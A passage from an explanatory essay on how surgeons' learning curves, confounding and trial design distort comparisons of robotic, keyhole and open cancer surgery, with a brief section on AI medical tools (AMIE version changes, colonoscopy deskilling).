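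Such a curve could appear even if no surgeon improved. If weak surgeons give up early, their patients appear only at the start of the curve. Vickers and Cronin (2010), in *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve*, describe a check for this, in which the group repeated the analysis using only surgeons who had done at least 100 operations. The 2007 result held up under the group's checks. However, surgeons without a fellowship (extra specialist training) began with recurrence rates similar to those of other surgeons but did not improve with practice.

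Keyhole surgery took longer to learn than open surgery. *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Savage and colleagues, 2009) analysed 4,702 patients of 29 surgeons and found that the risk of recurrence had barely fallen after 250 operations. Surgeons who had previously done open prostate removals got worse results than those who had not. After 100 keyhole operations, the predicted risk was 20.1% for patients of surgeons with open experience and 7.8% for patients of those without it. The researchers suggest that open surgeons may misread the camera image because they expect the anatomy to look as it does in open surgery. Only five of the surgeons had done 250 or more keyhole operations, so the estimates at that level of experience depend on very few people.

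In robotic surgery, by contrast, Bravi, Dell'Oglio and colleagues (2023) found no statistically significant relationship between surgeons' experience and biochemical recurrence among 8,101 patients of 46 surgeons (*The Surgical Learning Curve for Biochemical Recurrence After Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy*).

| Study | Method | Predicted five-year recurrence, by number of earlier operations |
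|---|---|---|
| Vickers and colleagues (2007) | open | 17.9% at 10; 10.7% at 250 |
| Vickers and colleagues (2009) | keyhole | 17% at 10; 16% at 250; 9% at 750 |
| Bravi and colleagues (2023) | robotic | 17.5% at 10; 17.3% at 250; 15.9% at 1,000 |

The rows do not show which method is best, because the studies covered different patients and defined recurrence slightly differently. The shapes of the curves are more informative. Bravi and colleagues plausibly suggest that surgeons who operate with robots may learn faster because they have simulators and more structured training. But the more experienced surgeons also had more patients with advanced cancers, and statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. Among men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate, the researchers did find a significant relationship between experience and recurrence.

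The same operation also has a clear learning curve when measured by the share of patients with cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, a sign that some cancer may remain in the body. *Positive Surgical Margins After Anterior Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2023) covers 13,090 patients. The predicted share fell from 26% for surgeons with 10 earlier operations to 14% for those with 2,000. However, this measure is not a reliable substitute for recurrence. Vickers and Cronin report that, in open surgery, individual surgeons' rates of positive margins and recurrence agreed poorly.

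### Two opposite biases

The figures for open surgery show how large the distortion can be. Suppose a new operation is as good as open surgery and takes as long to learn. If a trial compares surgeons who have done 10 of the new operations with surgeons who have done 250 open ones, recurrence will be 17.9% with the new operation and 10.7% with open surgery, so the new operation will look 7.2 percentage points worse even though it is equally good.

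The opposite error is to publish results only from expert centres. If surgeons who have done a new operation 250 times report a recurrence rate of 10.7%, and a reader compares it with the 17.9% at an ordinary hospital whose surgeons have done the old operation only 10 times, the new operation will look 7.2 percentage points better.

One Australian surgeon's results show how inexperience with a new method can make it look worse. Thompson, Egger and colleagues (2014), in *Superior quality of life and improved surgical margins are achievable*, followed 1,552 men treated by a surgeon who had already done 3,000 open prostate removals and was learning robotic surgery. The robotic patients did worse at first, but their scores for sexual function overtook those of the open patients after 99 robotic operations, and their scores for early bladder control after 182. Sexual function kept improving until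 about 600 to 700 operations. A study that stopped after 90 robotic operations would have favoured open surgery on both measures, even though a study of only the last 100 would have favoured the robot.

The review *Functional outcomes after laparoscopic versus robotic-assisted rectal resection* notes that many of the studies it covers reported surgeons' first robotic operations without adjusting for learning. Beginners do not always get measurably worse results, however. *Clinical outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic colorectal surgery* (Rehman, Moussa and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 studies from the early adoption of robots and found no significant difference between robotic and keyhole surgery in early complications or deaths within 30 days.

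In a large study by Bravi and colleagues, five surgeons with at least 500 robotic operations each treated 53% of the patients, while the 21 surgeons with fewer than 100 treated only 8%. An average over all the patients therefore mostly describes the results of a few very experienced surgeons.

### Learning effects in the ROLARR trial

ROLARR was an international randomised trial that compared robotic with keyhole surgery for rectal cancer. Its main outcome was conversion to open surgery. Each surgeon did both kinds of operation, and before joining had to have done at least 30 robotic or keyhole operations for rectal cancer, including at least 10 of each. *Statistical issues in the design of randomised surgical trials* (Marshall, Holloway and Brown, 2011) describes this minimum as meant to ensure that surgeons were past the first part of their learning curve.

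The main analysis found no significant advantage for the robot, with an odds ratio of 0.61 and an interval of 0.31 to 1.21. (The odds of conversion are the number of converted operations divided by the number not converted. An odds ratio below 1 here means lower odds with the robot.)

*Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) then examined whether the surgeons were still learning during the trial. Surgeons had reported how many operations they had done about every three months, so the researchers could estimate each surgeon's experience on the day of each trial operation. The median patient had a surgeon with 91 earlier keyhole operations and only 50 robotic ones.

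The estimated odds ratio roughly halved with each doubling of robotic experience. It was 0.97 for a surgeon with 30 earlier robotic operations, 0.56 for one with 50, and 0.27 (interval 0.08 to 0.84) for one with 100. By the same equation, a surgeon with only 10, the minimum for joining, would have an odds ratio of about 3.2 in favour of keyhole surgery, though this estimate is very uncertain. More keyhole experience made no notable difference. It seems that the surgeons had already mastered keyhole surgery but many were still learning to use the robot.

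Corrigan and colleagues conclude that the robot does reduce conversions when the surgeon has substantial robotic experience. Their analysis is a good reason to think so, but it is weaker evidence than the trial because the type of operation was randomly assigned and the surgeon's experience was not. Surgeons with 100 robotic operations may also have had more talent for the robot or better-trained teams.

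The numbers are also small, with only 47 of the 466 operations in the main analysis ending in conversion. Two surgeons with a lot of robotic experience but little keyhole experience treated 49 patients and converted one operation. Leaving out that patient made the estimated effect of robotic experience considerably stronger. The model also assumed that all surgeons learn at the same rate, because a version that let the rate vary did not produce stable results.

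### Minimum-case rules and expertise-based trials

*Feasibility of robotic-assisted surgery in advanced rectal cancer* criticises the ROLARR trial for not defining robotic proficiency strictly enough. But only about a quarter of the patients in ROLARR had a surgeon who had performed more than 100 robotic operations, so requiring that much experience would have excluded most of the patients and left a result that applied to few hospitals.

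Any threshold is also partly arbitrary. Thompson and colleagues found that different outcomes levelled off at different points, even for one surgeon. A count of operations also does not reflect how often the surgeon operated. Corrigan and colleagues point out that a surgeon who did 30 operations in three months is probably more proficient than one who did 30 over three years.

An expertise-based trial randomly assigns each patient to a surgeon who specialises in one of the methods being compared, so no surgeon has to use a method they have not mastered. In a trial of robotic surgery, some patients would go to robotic specialists and the rest to keyhole specialists.

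In an expertise-based trial, different surgeons perform each operation, so if the better surgeons have taken up the robot, their skill will make it look better than it is. Vickers and Cronin report that recurrence rates varied between surgeons even after adjustment for experience, so this is a real risk. Including many surgeons on each side can reduce it, but this requires enough hospitals with both kinds of specialist. ROLARR largely avoided the problem by having each surgeon do both operations, but it then compared a familiar method with a less familiar one. An expertise-based trial also doesn't show what results a hospital will get while its own surgeons are learning.

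### Buxton's law and the first patients

In the 1980s the British health economist Martin Buxton observed that it always seems too early to evaluate a new technology until suddenly it is too late. Early on, supporters can fairly object that surgeons are still learning and the machine is still improving. A few years later, hospitals have paid for the machine, patients ask for it, and fewer surgeons practise the old method. By then, few people are willing to have patients randomly assigned to one operation or the other.

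Both problems affected the ROLARR trial. Many of its hospitals had bought their first robot at about the time they joined, so the trial came early in their surgeons' experience with it. But the results came out in 2017, 17 years after the da Vinci robot went on the American market.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by starting a trial early and recording each surgeon's experience throughout, as ROLARR did. They can then estimate results at each stage of learning without deciding in advance when surgeons have finished learning. Such a trial needs enough patients at every stage, and ROLARR's wide confidence intervals show how hard it is to recruit them.

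The first patients bear most of the harm of the learning period, while later patients get most of the benefit. Vickers and colleagues estimate that, in open surgery, cancer returned in about seven more men in every hundred when the surgeon had done 10 operations than when the surgeon had done 250. In Thompson and colleagues' study, the early robotic patients could presumably have had open surgery from the same surgeon, who had done it 3,000 times. Thompson and colleagues doubt that the learning period is justifiable for surgeons who operate rarely or are near retirement.

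Dubeck cites a study of American hospitals in which complications of robotic prostate removal fell from 11.75% to 8.93% within a surgeon's first 100 cases. When Dubeck wrote in 2014, professional bodies had not agreed on training standards, so each hospital had to set its own. Tacoma General Hospital in Washington State required practice on a simulator or something similar, training on live animals, and at least two supervised operations. Practice on simulators and animals means some early mistakes don't happen on patients, but two supervised operations are far fewer than the 100 or more in these learning curves.

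### New versions of an AI system

Doctors also have to learn how to question an AI system, which of its answers to check, and what it tends to miss. A trial in their first month of use may therefore understate what they could later achieve with it, and a trial with hand-picked enthusiasts may overstate what other doctors will achieve.

The system is also likely to change during or soon after the trial. Some of what users have learned will still apply to the new version, but some may mislead them, much as experience of open surgery seemed to hinder keyhole surgeons. Buxton's law therefore applies even more strongly to AI, because a slow trial may not produce results until after the developer has withdrawn the version tested.

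Google's medical system AMIE shows how quickly a finding about a system's design can become outdated. In June 2026, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced a study in *Nature* of AMIE's ability to manage illnesses over several appointments. The version in the main study used a specially trained form of an older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two specialised programs, or agents. One talked with the patient and reasoned in steps, and the other drafted treatment plans from clinical guidelines.

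The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) tests whether these agents still helped when the researchers replaced the older model with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each version of the system handled 100 simulated patients over three visits, and another AI program rated the results. The table gives the share of visits rated favourably on three of the many criteria, using the standard form of each model.

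| Criterion | 1.5 Flash, simple prompt | 1.5 Flash, both agents | 2.5 Flash, simple prompt | 2.5 Flash, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about family history | 64.3% | 84.7% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Monitoring and adjusting treatment | 67.0% | 82.3% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Appropriate management plan | 77.7% | 79.0% | 95.0% | 93.7% |

The paper describes the agents' benefits as "far less pronounced" with the newer model. On management plans, the full system from the main study scored 72.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash with only a simple prompt scored 95.0%. Most of the specialised design's advantage had disappeared because the newer model did well without it.

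Some of the advantage may have remained. Scores near 100% leave little room for improvement, and the agents still cut the share of unfavourable ratings for monitoring treatment from 8.7% to 3.7%. The test also has a serious weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as the doctor, played the patients and rated the conversations, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

The newer model was clearly better on these ratings, but a developer cannot assume that a result for one version, or an explanation of why it did well, applies to the next.

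### Changes in the doctors

The professionals in a comparison can also change. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, asked how well endoscopists worked without such a program after getting used to one.

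The study took place at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres introduced AI late in 2021. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before then and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), as HMP Global Learning Network reported. A comment in the same journal, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine.

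The study was observational and compared different patients at different times. It accounted for age and sex, but a heavier workload or a change in which patients came could also have lowered detection. A comparison group of endoscopists who did not use AI during the same months would have helped rule out these causes. The study was also too short to show a lasting loss of skill, and the endoscopists may instead have paid less attention when the program was off.

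Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's findings as a reassuring signal. Using AI might teach some endoscopists to recognise growths they would otherwise have overlooked. Deskilling is therefore a plausible risk, but researchers have not yet established it.

A change in doctors' unaided performance, in either direction, would alter the comparison with AI. Suppose endoscopists using AI find adenomas in 30% of colonoscopies. The benefit of AI would be 1.6 percentage points over the earlier unaided rate in Poland but 7.6 points over the later rate, even though the program had not improved. Hospitals can guard against this error by measuring how well their doctors work unaided before introducing the software.

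## What randomised trials and observational studies of robotic surgery found

Differences between patients can distort a comparison as much as differences in surgeons' experience. Suppose 5% of low-risk patients and 20% of high-risk patients have complications, whichever operation they have. If 80% of the robotic patients but only 40% of the open patients are low-risk, the overall complication rates are:

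**robotic: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%**

**open: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%**

Confounding makes the robot appear to prevent six complications in every hundred operations, although it has no effect. A large sample would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias. With 500,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 5.9 to 6.1 percentage points.

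If the hospital recorded who was high-risk, researchers can remove the error by comparing patients at the same risk, 5% with 5% and 20% with 20%. When they need to allow for many characteristics, they often compare patients with similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient with those recorded characteristics would have robotic surgery.

For several operations, researchers have published both observational studies and randomised trials, so it is possible to check how often the two agree.

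### Prostate removal

Observational studies of prostate surgery gave conflicting results on which method was better. The 2009 analysis of US Medicare claims found more incontinence and erectile dysfunction after minimally invasive surgery than after open surgery. The urologist Dr Cooperberg objected that diagnosis codes are an unreliable measure of quality of life, according to Urology Times' *Men undergoing open and robot-assisted radical prostatectomy have similar quality of life*.

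Three years later, two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) favoured robotic surgery. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of studies reporting urinary continence recovery* (Artibani, 2012) found better bladder control at 12 months after robotic surgery than after open or keyhole surgery. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Studies Reporting Potency Rates* (Guazzoni, 2012) found better erectile function after robotic surgery than after open surgery. *The Comparative Harms of Open and Robotic Prostatectomy* (2016) followed 2,438 American men and also found better urinary function at six months after robotic surgery.

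The first randomised comparison with open surgery took place in Brisbane. Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy*, randomly assigned 163 men to each operation. The main outcomes were urinary function, sexual function and control of the cancer. After 12 weeks, urinary and sexual function scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

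The two-year results were also close. Coughlin, Yaxley and colleagues (2018), in *Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy*, reported average urinary scores of 91.3 with the robot and 90.9 with open surgery, on a scale where 100 is best. Average sexual function scores were 45.7 and 46.9. The published intervals for each group imply that the robot's effect was between about 2 points worse and 3 points better for urinary function, and between about 8 points worse and 5 better for sexual function. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit for urinary function but is less conclusive about sexual function.

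Robotic surgery did worse than open surgery on one measure of cancer control and better on another. Cancer cells reached the edge of the removed tissue in 15% of patients who had robotic surgery and 10% of those who had open surgery, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two years later the cancer had returned, judged by PSA, in four robotic patients (3%) and 13 open patients (9%), a statistically significant difference. Coughlin and colleagues advised caution about the recurrence result because the trial did not standardise care after surgery and some men had further cancer treatment. There were also only 17 recurrences, so different outcomes in a few patients could have changed the result considerably.

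One surgeon did the robotic operations and another did the open ones, so the trial compared two surgeons as well as two methods. A blog post from the journal BJU International, *Robotic surgery trial exposes limitations of randomised study design*, predicted "anything BUT agreement" about the findings. Yaxley and colleagues advised patients to choose an experienced surgeon they trusted rather than a particular method.

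A much larger non-randomised study had similar results for bladder control. According to the review *Radical Prostatectomy*, it followed 1,847 men after robotic surgery and 778 after open surgery. A year later, 21.3% of the robotic surgery group and 20.2% of the open surgery group were incontinent. More men in the robotic surgery group had recovered erectile function (30% against 25%), but by two years the functional results were similar.

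The German trial LAP-01 compared the robot with keyhole surgery and avoided the problem of having one surgeon for each method by using 15 surgeons. Stolzenburg, Holze and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic-assisted Versus Laparoscopic Surgery*, randomised 782 men at four hospitals. They assigned three men to the robot for every one to keyhole surgery, because most German patients prefer the robot and might otherwise have refused to take part. The patients did not learn which operation they had had until three months later.

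By then 54% of the robotic group and 46% of the keyhole group were continent, meaning they used no pad or only a dry safety pad. The difference was 8.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 17. *Robotic-assisted Versus Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy* (Stolzenburg, Holze and colleagues, 2022) reported that the difference had shrunk to 3.2 points at 12 months and was no longer statistically significant. The robot seems to have helped some men regain control sooner, without clearly changing how many eventually did.

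The robot may not have caused all of the early benefit. After removing the prostate, surgeons join the bladder to the urethra. They used one continuous stitch in 98% of the robotic operations but only 6% of the keyhole ones, where they usually tied separate stitches. If the robot makes continuous stitching easier, this is one way it helps patients, but the trial partly measured a difference in stitching if keyhole surgeons could easily have used the same stitch.

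LAP-01 also found that the share of men able to have intercourse was about 15 percentage points higher after robotic surgery, at 3, 6 and 12 months. However, this result comes from 310 men who had been potent before surgery and whose surgeons had spared the nerves, a group the researchers chose after the trial had begun producing results. The finding is promising but needs a trial designed to test it.

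### Rectal cancer

The rectum lies deep in the pelvis, where rigid instruments are hard to manoeuvre, so a robot with wrists might be especially useful there. Observational data supported this idea. *Robotic Low Anterior Resection for Rectal Cancer* (Speicher et al., 2015) used data on 6,403 eligible patients from a US cancer database. Among patients matched by propensity score, surgeons converted 9.5% of robotic operations to open surgery, compared with 16.4% of keyhole operations.

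ROLARR, the international trial whose learning effects Corrigan and colleagues examined, tested the same outcome in 471 patients at 29 sites. Surgeons converted to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of keyhole ones. The confidence interval for this difference of 4.1 percentage points ran from 1.4 points in favour of keyhole surgery to 9.6 points in favour of robotic surgery. Complications, bladder function and sexual function were similar, and robotic operations cost about $1,100 more, according to the review *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* (2025).

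ROLARR was too small to show that the robot does not reduce conversions, though many people read it as proof of that. Its planners expected surgeons to convert 25% of keyhole operations and hoped the robot would halve that share. Surgeons converted only about half as many keyhole operations as expected, which left far fewer conversions to compare. The trial's estimate is compatible with both no effect and the benefit seen in the American database.

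A larger Chinese trial, REAL, then found clearer benefits. It randomised 1,240 patients with cancer of the middle or lower rectum at 11 centres. Complications affected 16.1% of the robotic group and 22.9% of the keyhole group. The main long-term outcome, published in 2025, was the return of cancer in or near the pelvis within three years, which happened in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the keyhole group. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.45 (interval 0.22 to 0.92), meaning that recurrences occurred at less than half the rate in the robotic group.

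Patients in the robotic group were also more likely to be alive and free of cancer at three years (87.2% against 83.4%) and had better urinary, sexual and bowel function, particularly in the first year. Overall survival was similar. REAL is the best evidence so far that a surgical robot can improve cancer control, although the percentages imply only about 30 recurrences near the pelvis in the whole trial.

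Another Chinese trial supports the short-term results. It randomised 347 patients with very low rectal tumours and found complications in 13.2% of the robotic group and 23.7% of the keyhole group. But Feng and colleagues ran both trials, so the second does not independently confirm the first. A separate trial, COLRAR, ended early with 295 patients because recruitment was slow. Surgeons removed the tumour with its surrounding tissue intact in 80.7% of robotic and 77.1% of keyhole operations, but the difference was not significant.

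Surgeons elsewhere may not get the same results as those in REAL. When *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* appeared in September 2025, major guidelines from the United States, Europe and Japan had not recommended the robot based on these trials. A second large trial with different surgeons would be the best way to find out whether the benefit is general.

### Bladder removal

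In *Perioperative Outcomes, Health Care Costs, and Survival After Robotic-assisted Versus Open Radical Cystectomy*, Hu and colleagues (2016) used US cancer and Medicare records to compare 439 patients who had robot-assisted surgery to remove a cancerous bladder with 7,308 who had open surgery. Survival was similar, and the patients who had robot-assisted surgery left hospital about a day sooner.

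The American trial RAZOR randomised 350 patients at 15 centres to robotic or open surgery. Its main outcome was two-year survival without cancer progression, which was 72.3% with robotic surgery and 71.6% with open surgery. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 9.6 percentage points worse with robotic surgery to 10.9 points better.

The researchers had decided in advance to count robotic surgery as non-inferior if its result was no more than 15 percentage points worse, and it met that standard. Medical Device Network reported that robotic surgery was "just as effective" as open surgery. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the trial could not rule out almost ten more deaths or progressions per hundred patients with robotic surgery. A doctor who would not accept that risk has little reason to be reassured that the result fell within the 15-point margin.

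RAZOR's surgeons removed the bladder with the robot but did the reconstruction through an incision. In the British trial iROC, surgeons did both with the robot. The trial randomised 338 patients at nine hospitals and counted the days each patient spent alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days. The median was 82 days with the robot and 80 with open surgery, and the adjusted difference was 2.2 days (interval 0.5 to 3.9).

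Blood clots affected 1.9% of patients who had robotic surgery and 8.3% of patients who had open surgery, and wound complications affected 5.6% and 16.0%. The team called the fall in clots "unexpected", according to Robotics and Innovation's *Robotic surgery is safer according to UK university study*. HospiMedica International's *Robotic Surgery Found to Be Safer, Reduces Patient Time in Hospital* (2022) reported that the chance of readmission halved.

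Everyone in iROC knew which operation each patient had received. Doctors who believed in the robot might have sent robotic patients home earlier, but this could hardly explain a fourfold difference in blood clots. The trial did not show that robotic surgery controlled cancer better than open surgery. After a median of about 18 months, the cancer had returned in 18% of robotic patients and 16% of open patients.

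iROC compared robotic surgery with open surgery, so its result does not show that the robot is better than hand-held keyhole instruments. Smaller incisions may account for much of the benefit. Coughlin and colleagues similarly attributed the robot's benefits in prostate surgery largely to its being minimally invasive.

### Cervical cancer

Surgeons often treat early cervical cancer with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb and the tissue around it. By 2018 many had switched from open to minimally invasive (keyhole) surgery, and observational studies had reassured them. *Laparoscopy versus laparotomy for the management of early stage cervical cancer* (Wang et al., 2015) pooled 12 studies. Patients who had keyhole surgery lost less blood, had fewer complications and went home about three days sooner than those who had open surgery.

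Five-year survival also looked the same. The hazard ratio for recurrence or death was 0.97, but its confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.68, so the studies were compatible with keyhole surgery raising the rate of recurrence or death by two-thirds.

*Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer* (Ramirez et al., 2018) reports the LACC trial, which randomised 631 women at 33 centres worldwide to one of the two operations. Surgeons had to submit the results of at least ten minimally invasive operations and two unedited videos before they could take part. The researchers expected to show that minimally invasive surgery was non-inferior to abdominal surgery, with a margin of 7.2 percentage points.

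After 4.5 years, 86.0% of women in the minimally invasive group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 96.5% in the open group, a difference of 10.6 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 16.4). Nineteen women had died in the minimally invasive group and three in the open group. The trial's safety committee had already stopped recruitment before it reached the planned 740 women. A final analysis in 2024 again found a higher death rate after minimally invasive surgery (hazard ratio 2.71, interval 1.32 to 5.59).

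Only 15.6% of the minimally invasive operations in LACC were robotic. The trial is therefore strong evidence against minimally invasive surgery as a whole, but it included too few robotic patients to judge the robot separately. The robot's wrists might conceivably have made the operation safer. However, surgeons have suggested that the instrument used to move the womb, or the gas in the abdomen, might spread cancer cells, and robotic surgery can involve both. The cause of the worse outcomes remains uncertain.

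An observational study published at the same time as LACC included many more robotic patients. *Survival after Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* (Melamed and colleagues, 2018) used propensity scores to compare minimally invasive with open surgery among 2,461 women in a US database. About 80% of the minimally invasive operations were robotic. Within four years, 9.1% of the women who had minimally invasive surgery had died, compared with 5.3% of those who had open surgery (hazard ratio 1.65, interval 1.22 to 2.22).

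Confounding is an unlikely explanation for that result. Women who had minimally invasive surgery tended to have smaller, lower-grade tumours and better insurance, so before adjustment they should have lived longer. The group also found that survival across the country had been stable before surgeons adopted minimally invasive surgery and began to fall afterwards.

*Survival After Minimally Invasive vs Open Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* (Nitecki and colleagues, 2020) then pooled 15 of the better observational studies, covering 9,499 women. Recurrence or death was 1.71 times as frequent after minimally invasive surgery (interval 1.36 to 2.15). The excess was no smaller in studies with a larger share of robotic operations. In contrast, *No survival difference between robotic and open radical hysterectomy for women with early-stage cervical cancer* (Alfonzo and colleagues,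 2019), a Swedish national study of 864 women, found no difference in survival between robotic and open surgery.

The evidence on robotic surgery for cervical cancer thus suggests harm but is less certain than the evidence on keyhole surgery. Researchers designed two later trials to test robotic surgery specifically. RACC, led from Sweden, planned to randomise 768 women to robotic or open surgery and compare recurrence over five years. The American trial ROCC planned to enrol 840 women and required surgeons to take precautions against spreading cancer cells. Such trials take most of a decade from first patient to final result, so surgeons have to decide how to operate before the results are available.

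The shorter stays and lower blood loss found in the earlier studies are real benefits, and LACC gives no reason to doubt them. But these benefits appear within days, while the excess recurrences took years to show. A patient would accept a few extra days in hospital to avoid a 10-percentage-point increase in the risk of recurrence or death.

### Pooling 230 studies

*The COMPARE Study*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Ricciardi, Seshadri-Kreaden and colleagues, is the largest summary of this literature. It covers seven cancer operations and combines 34 randomised trials, 74 prospective studies (which follow patients forward without randomising them) and 122 studies of large databases. The studies included about 1.2 million robotic, 1.1 million keyhole and 1.6 million open operations.

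Four of the eight authors worked for Intuitive, the robot's manufacturer. The article discloses this and names no separate funder. Two of the four also judged how prone each study was to bias. An independent team would have been a better choice for that task, though these ties don't make the numbers wrong.

The pooled results favour the robot on most outcomes. An odds ratio below 1 means the robot did better. Against keyhole surgery, the odds ratio was 0.44 for conversion to open surgery, 0.90 for complications and 0.86 for death within 30 days. Against open surgery, it was 0.56 for complications and 0.54 for death. The article also gives separate results for each type of study, which are more informative. The brackets show 95% intervals.

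| Outcome | Randomised trials | Prospective studies | Database studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion, robotic v keyhole | 0.54 (0.38–0.75) | 0.56 (0.39–0.78) | 0.43 (0.38–0.48) |
| Complications, robotic v keyhole | 0.85 (0.73–0.99) | 0.81 (0.67–0.97) | 0.91 (0.85–0.99) |
| Readmission, robotic v keyhole | 1.03 (0.67–1.58) | 0.86 (0.37–2.03) | 0.90 (0.82–0.99) |
| Death, robotic v keyhole | 0.62 (0.26–1.47) | 0.65 (0.20–2.11) | 0.84 (0.74–0.96) |
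| Complications, robotic v open | 0.70 (0.50–0.98) | 0.58 (0.39–0.87) | 0.56 (0.51–0.62) |
| Death, robotic v open | 2.90 (0.12–72.60) | 0.12 (0.01–1.13) | 0.55 (0.47–0.63) |

In all three types of study, surgeons switched to open surgery less often in robotic operations than in keyhole ones. Robotic operations also had fewer complications, although the benefit over keyhole surgery was small and the interval from the trials almost reached 1. These results are good reasons to believe that the robot helps patients in the first month after some cancer operations.

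The evidence for fewer deaths is much weaker. Only the database studies show significantly fewer deaths with the robot. The trials that compared it with open surgery recorded a single death, in the robotic group, so they show almost nothing about mortality. Confounding could easily produce the result in the databases. In the invented example at the start of this section, it produced an odds ratio of 0.53 for complications even though the robot had no effect.

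Ricciardi and colleagues also estimate savings of about $1.5 million per 1,000 patients from the lower complication rate of robotic surgery (17.9%, against 25.2% for open surgery). This estimate assumes that the robot caused the whole difference. But almost 99% of the robotic patients used to calculate those rates came from database studies, and the trials alone found a smaller effect.

COMPARE covers only outcomes during surgery and in the first 30 days afterwards. One of its seven operations is hysterectomy, including for cervical cancer, so a patient whose cancer returned two years later would count as a success. COMPARE states that its results may not apply to long-term cancer control.

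Independent reviews of trials are less favourable to robotic surgery. *Laparoscopic versus robotic abdominal and pelvic surgery* (Kawka, Fong and Gall, 2023) reviewed 45 trials comparing robotic with keyhole surgery in 7,364 patients. Of the 35 trials that reported overall complications, 31 found no significant difference. Robotic surgery took longer in 16 of 31 trials and cost more in 11 of 13.

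Counting significant results this way can hide a real benefit, because a small trial will usually miss a modest effect. The other four trials all favoured the robot. If robotic and keyhole surgery were equally safe, about one trial in 35 would favour each by chance. The pattern fits the small reduction in complications that COMPARE found in its trials. However, Kawka and colleagues judged only seven of the 45 trials to have a low risk of bias.

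Pooling can also introduce errors. In *Robotic versus laparoscopic and open surgery for endometrial cancer*, De Angelis, Arseni and colleagues (2026) combined three reports on cancer of the womb lining and found conversions in 0.7% of robotic and 8.4% of keyhole operations. But two of the three reports describe the same Finnish patients, so the analysis counted them twice. Counting them once gives one conversion in 92 robotic operations and seven in 94 keyhole ones. That still favours the robot, but the evidence is weaker than the published result suggests.

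Salem, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating safety and quality of robotic-assisted gastric cancer surgery*, found 90 studies of surgery for stomach cancer, only three of them randomised. Complications serious enough to need at least drug treatment were less common with the robot (odds ratio 0.74, interval 0.64 to 0.86). But they rated the certainty of this evidence as "very low" and found that results varied with industry funding, among other things.

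Some trials outside the pelvis have found clear advantages for the robot. Surgery for cancer of the gullet can damage a nerve that controls the voice. In REVATE, a trial of 203 patients at three Asian centres, this nerve was still paralysed six months later in 5.8% of patients after robotic surgery and 20% after keyhole surgery. In several other trials, the robot did no better than other methods. One of these was RIVAL, which compared it with keyhole repair of groin hernias in 102 patients. The robot seems to help most in confined spaces near delicate structures, as its designers intended.

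### The limits of surgical trials

Surgeons always know which operation they are doing, and patients usually do too. A patient who is pleased to have had the robot may report less pain or better function, and a nurse may encourage that patient to get up sooner. LAP-01 shows that researchers can sometimes keep patients from knowing which operation they had for a few months. Independent staff who don't know the operation can also judge the outcomes. In Brisbane, a pathologist examined the tissue without knowing how the surgeon had removed it.

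Many trials are also small, and they can lose patients after randomisation. *Robotic versus open partial pancreatoduodenectomy (EUROPA)*, which compared robotic with open surgery for removing part of the pancreas, randomised 81 patients but analysed only 62. Nine robotic patients and three open patients were excluded from the main analysis because they turned out to need a different operation. If surgeons decide this partly based on the method they are using, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Complication scores were similar (34.0 and 36.5), but a trial of this size could have missed an important difference.

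In LAP-01, 57 of the 718 men in the main analysis did not get the operation they were assigned, usually because the right operating room was not free. The researchers still counted each man in his original group, a rule called intention to treat. This preserves the balance that randomisation created, but it makes two methods look more alike than they are. When they counted only men who had been treated as assigned and had complete diaries, the difference in early continence rose from 8.7 to about 11 percentage points.

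Trials also tend to take place in specialist centres. In LAP-01, all but one of the surgeons had done more than 150 operations of each type, so its results may not apply to smaller hospitals. Ricciardi and colleagues reasonably argue that large databases can fill this gap, because they include ordinary surgeons and a wider range of patients.

### When observational evidence is enough

Some harms are too rare for any realistic trial to measure. When surgeons remove a gallbladder, they occasionally cut the main bile duct by mistake, which can require major reconstruction. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata and colleagues, 2023) examined this injury in about a million US Medicare patients who had the operation between 2010 and 2019. It occurred in 0.7% of robotic operations and 0.2% of laparoscopic (keyhole) ones, a relative risk of 3.16 (interval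 2.57 to 3.75).

Perhaps surgeons used the robot for more difficult gallbladders. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, give a formula for how much a difference of that kind could explain:

**largest false ratio = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)**

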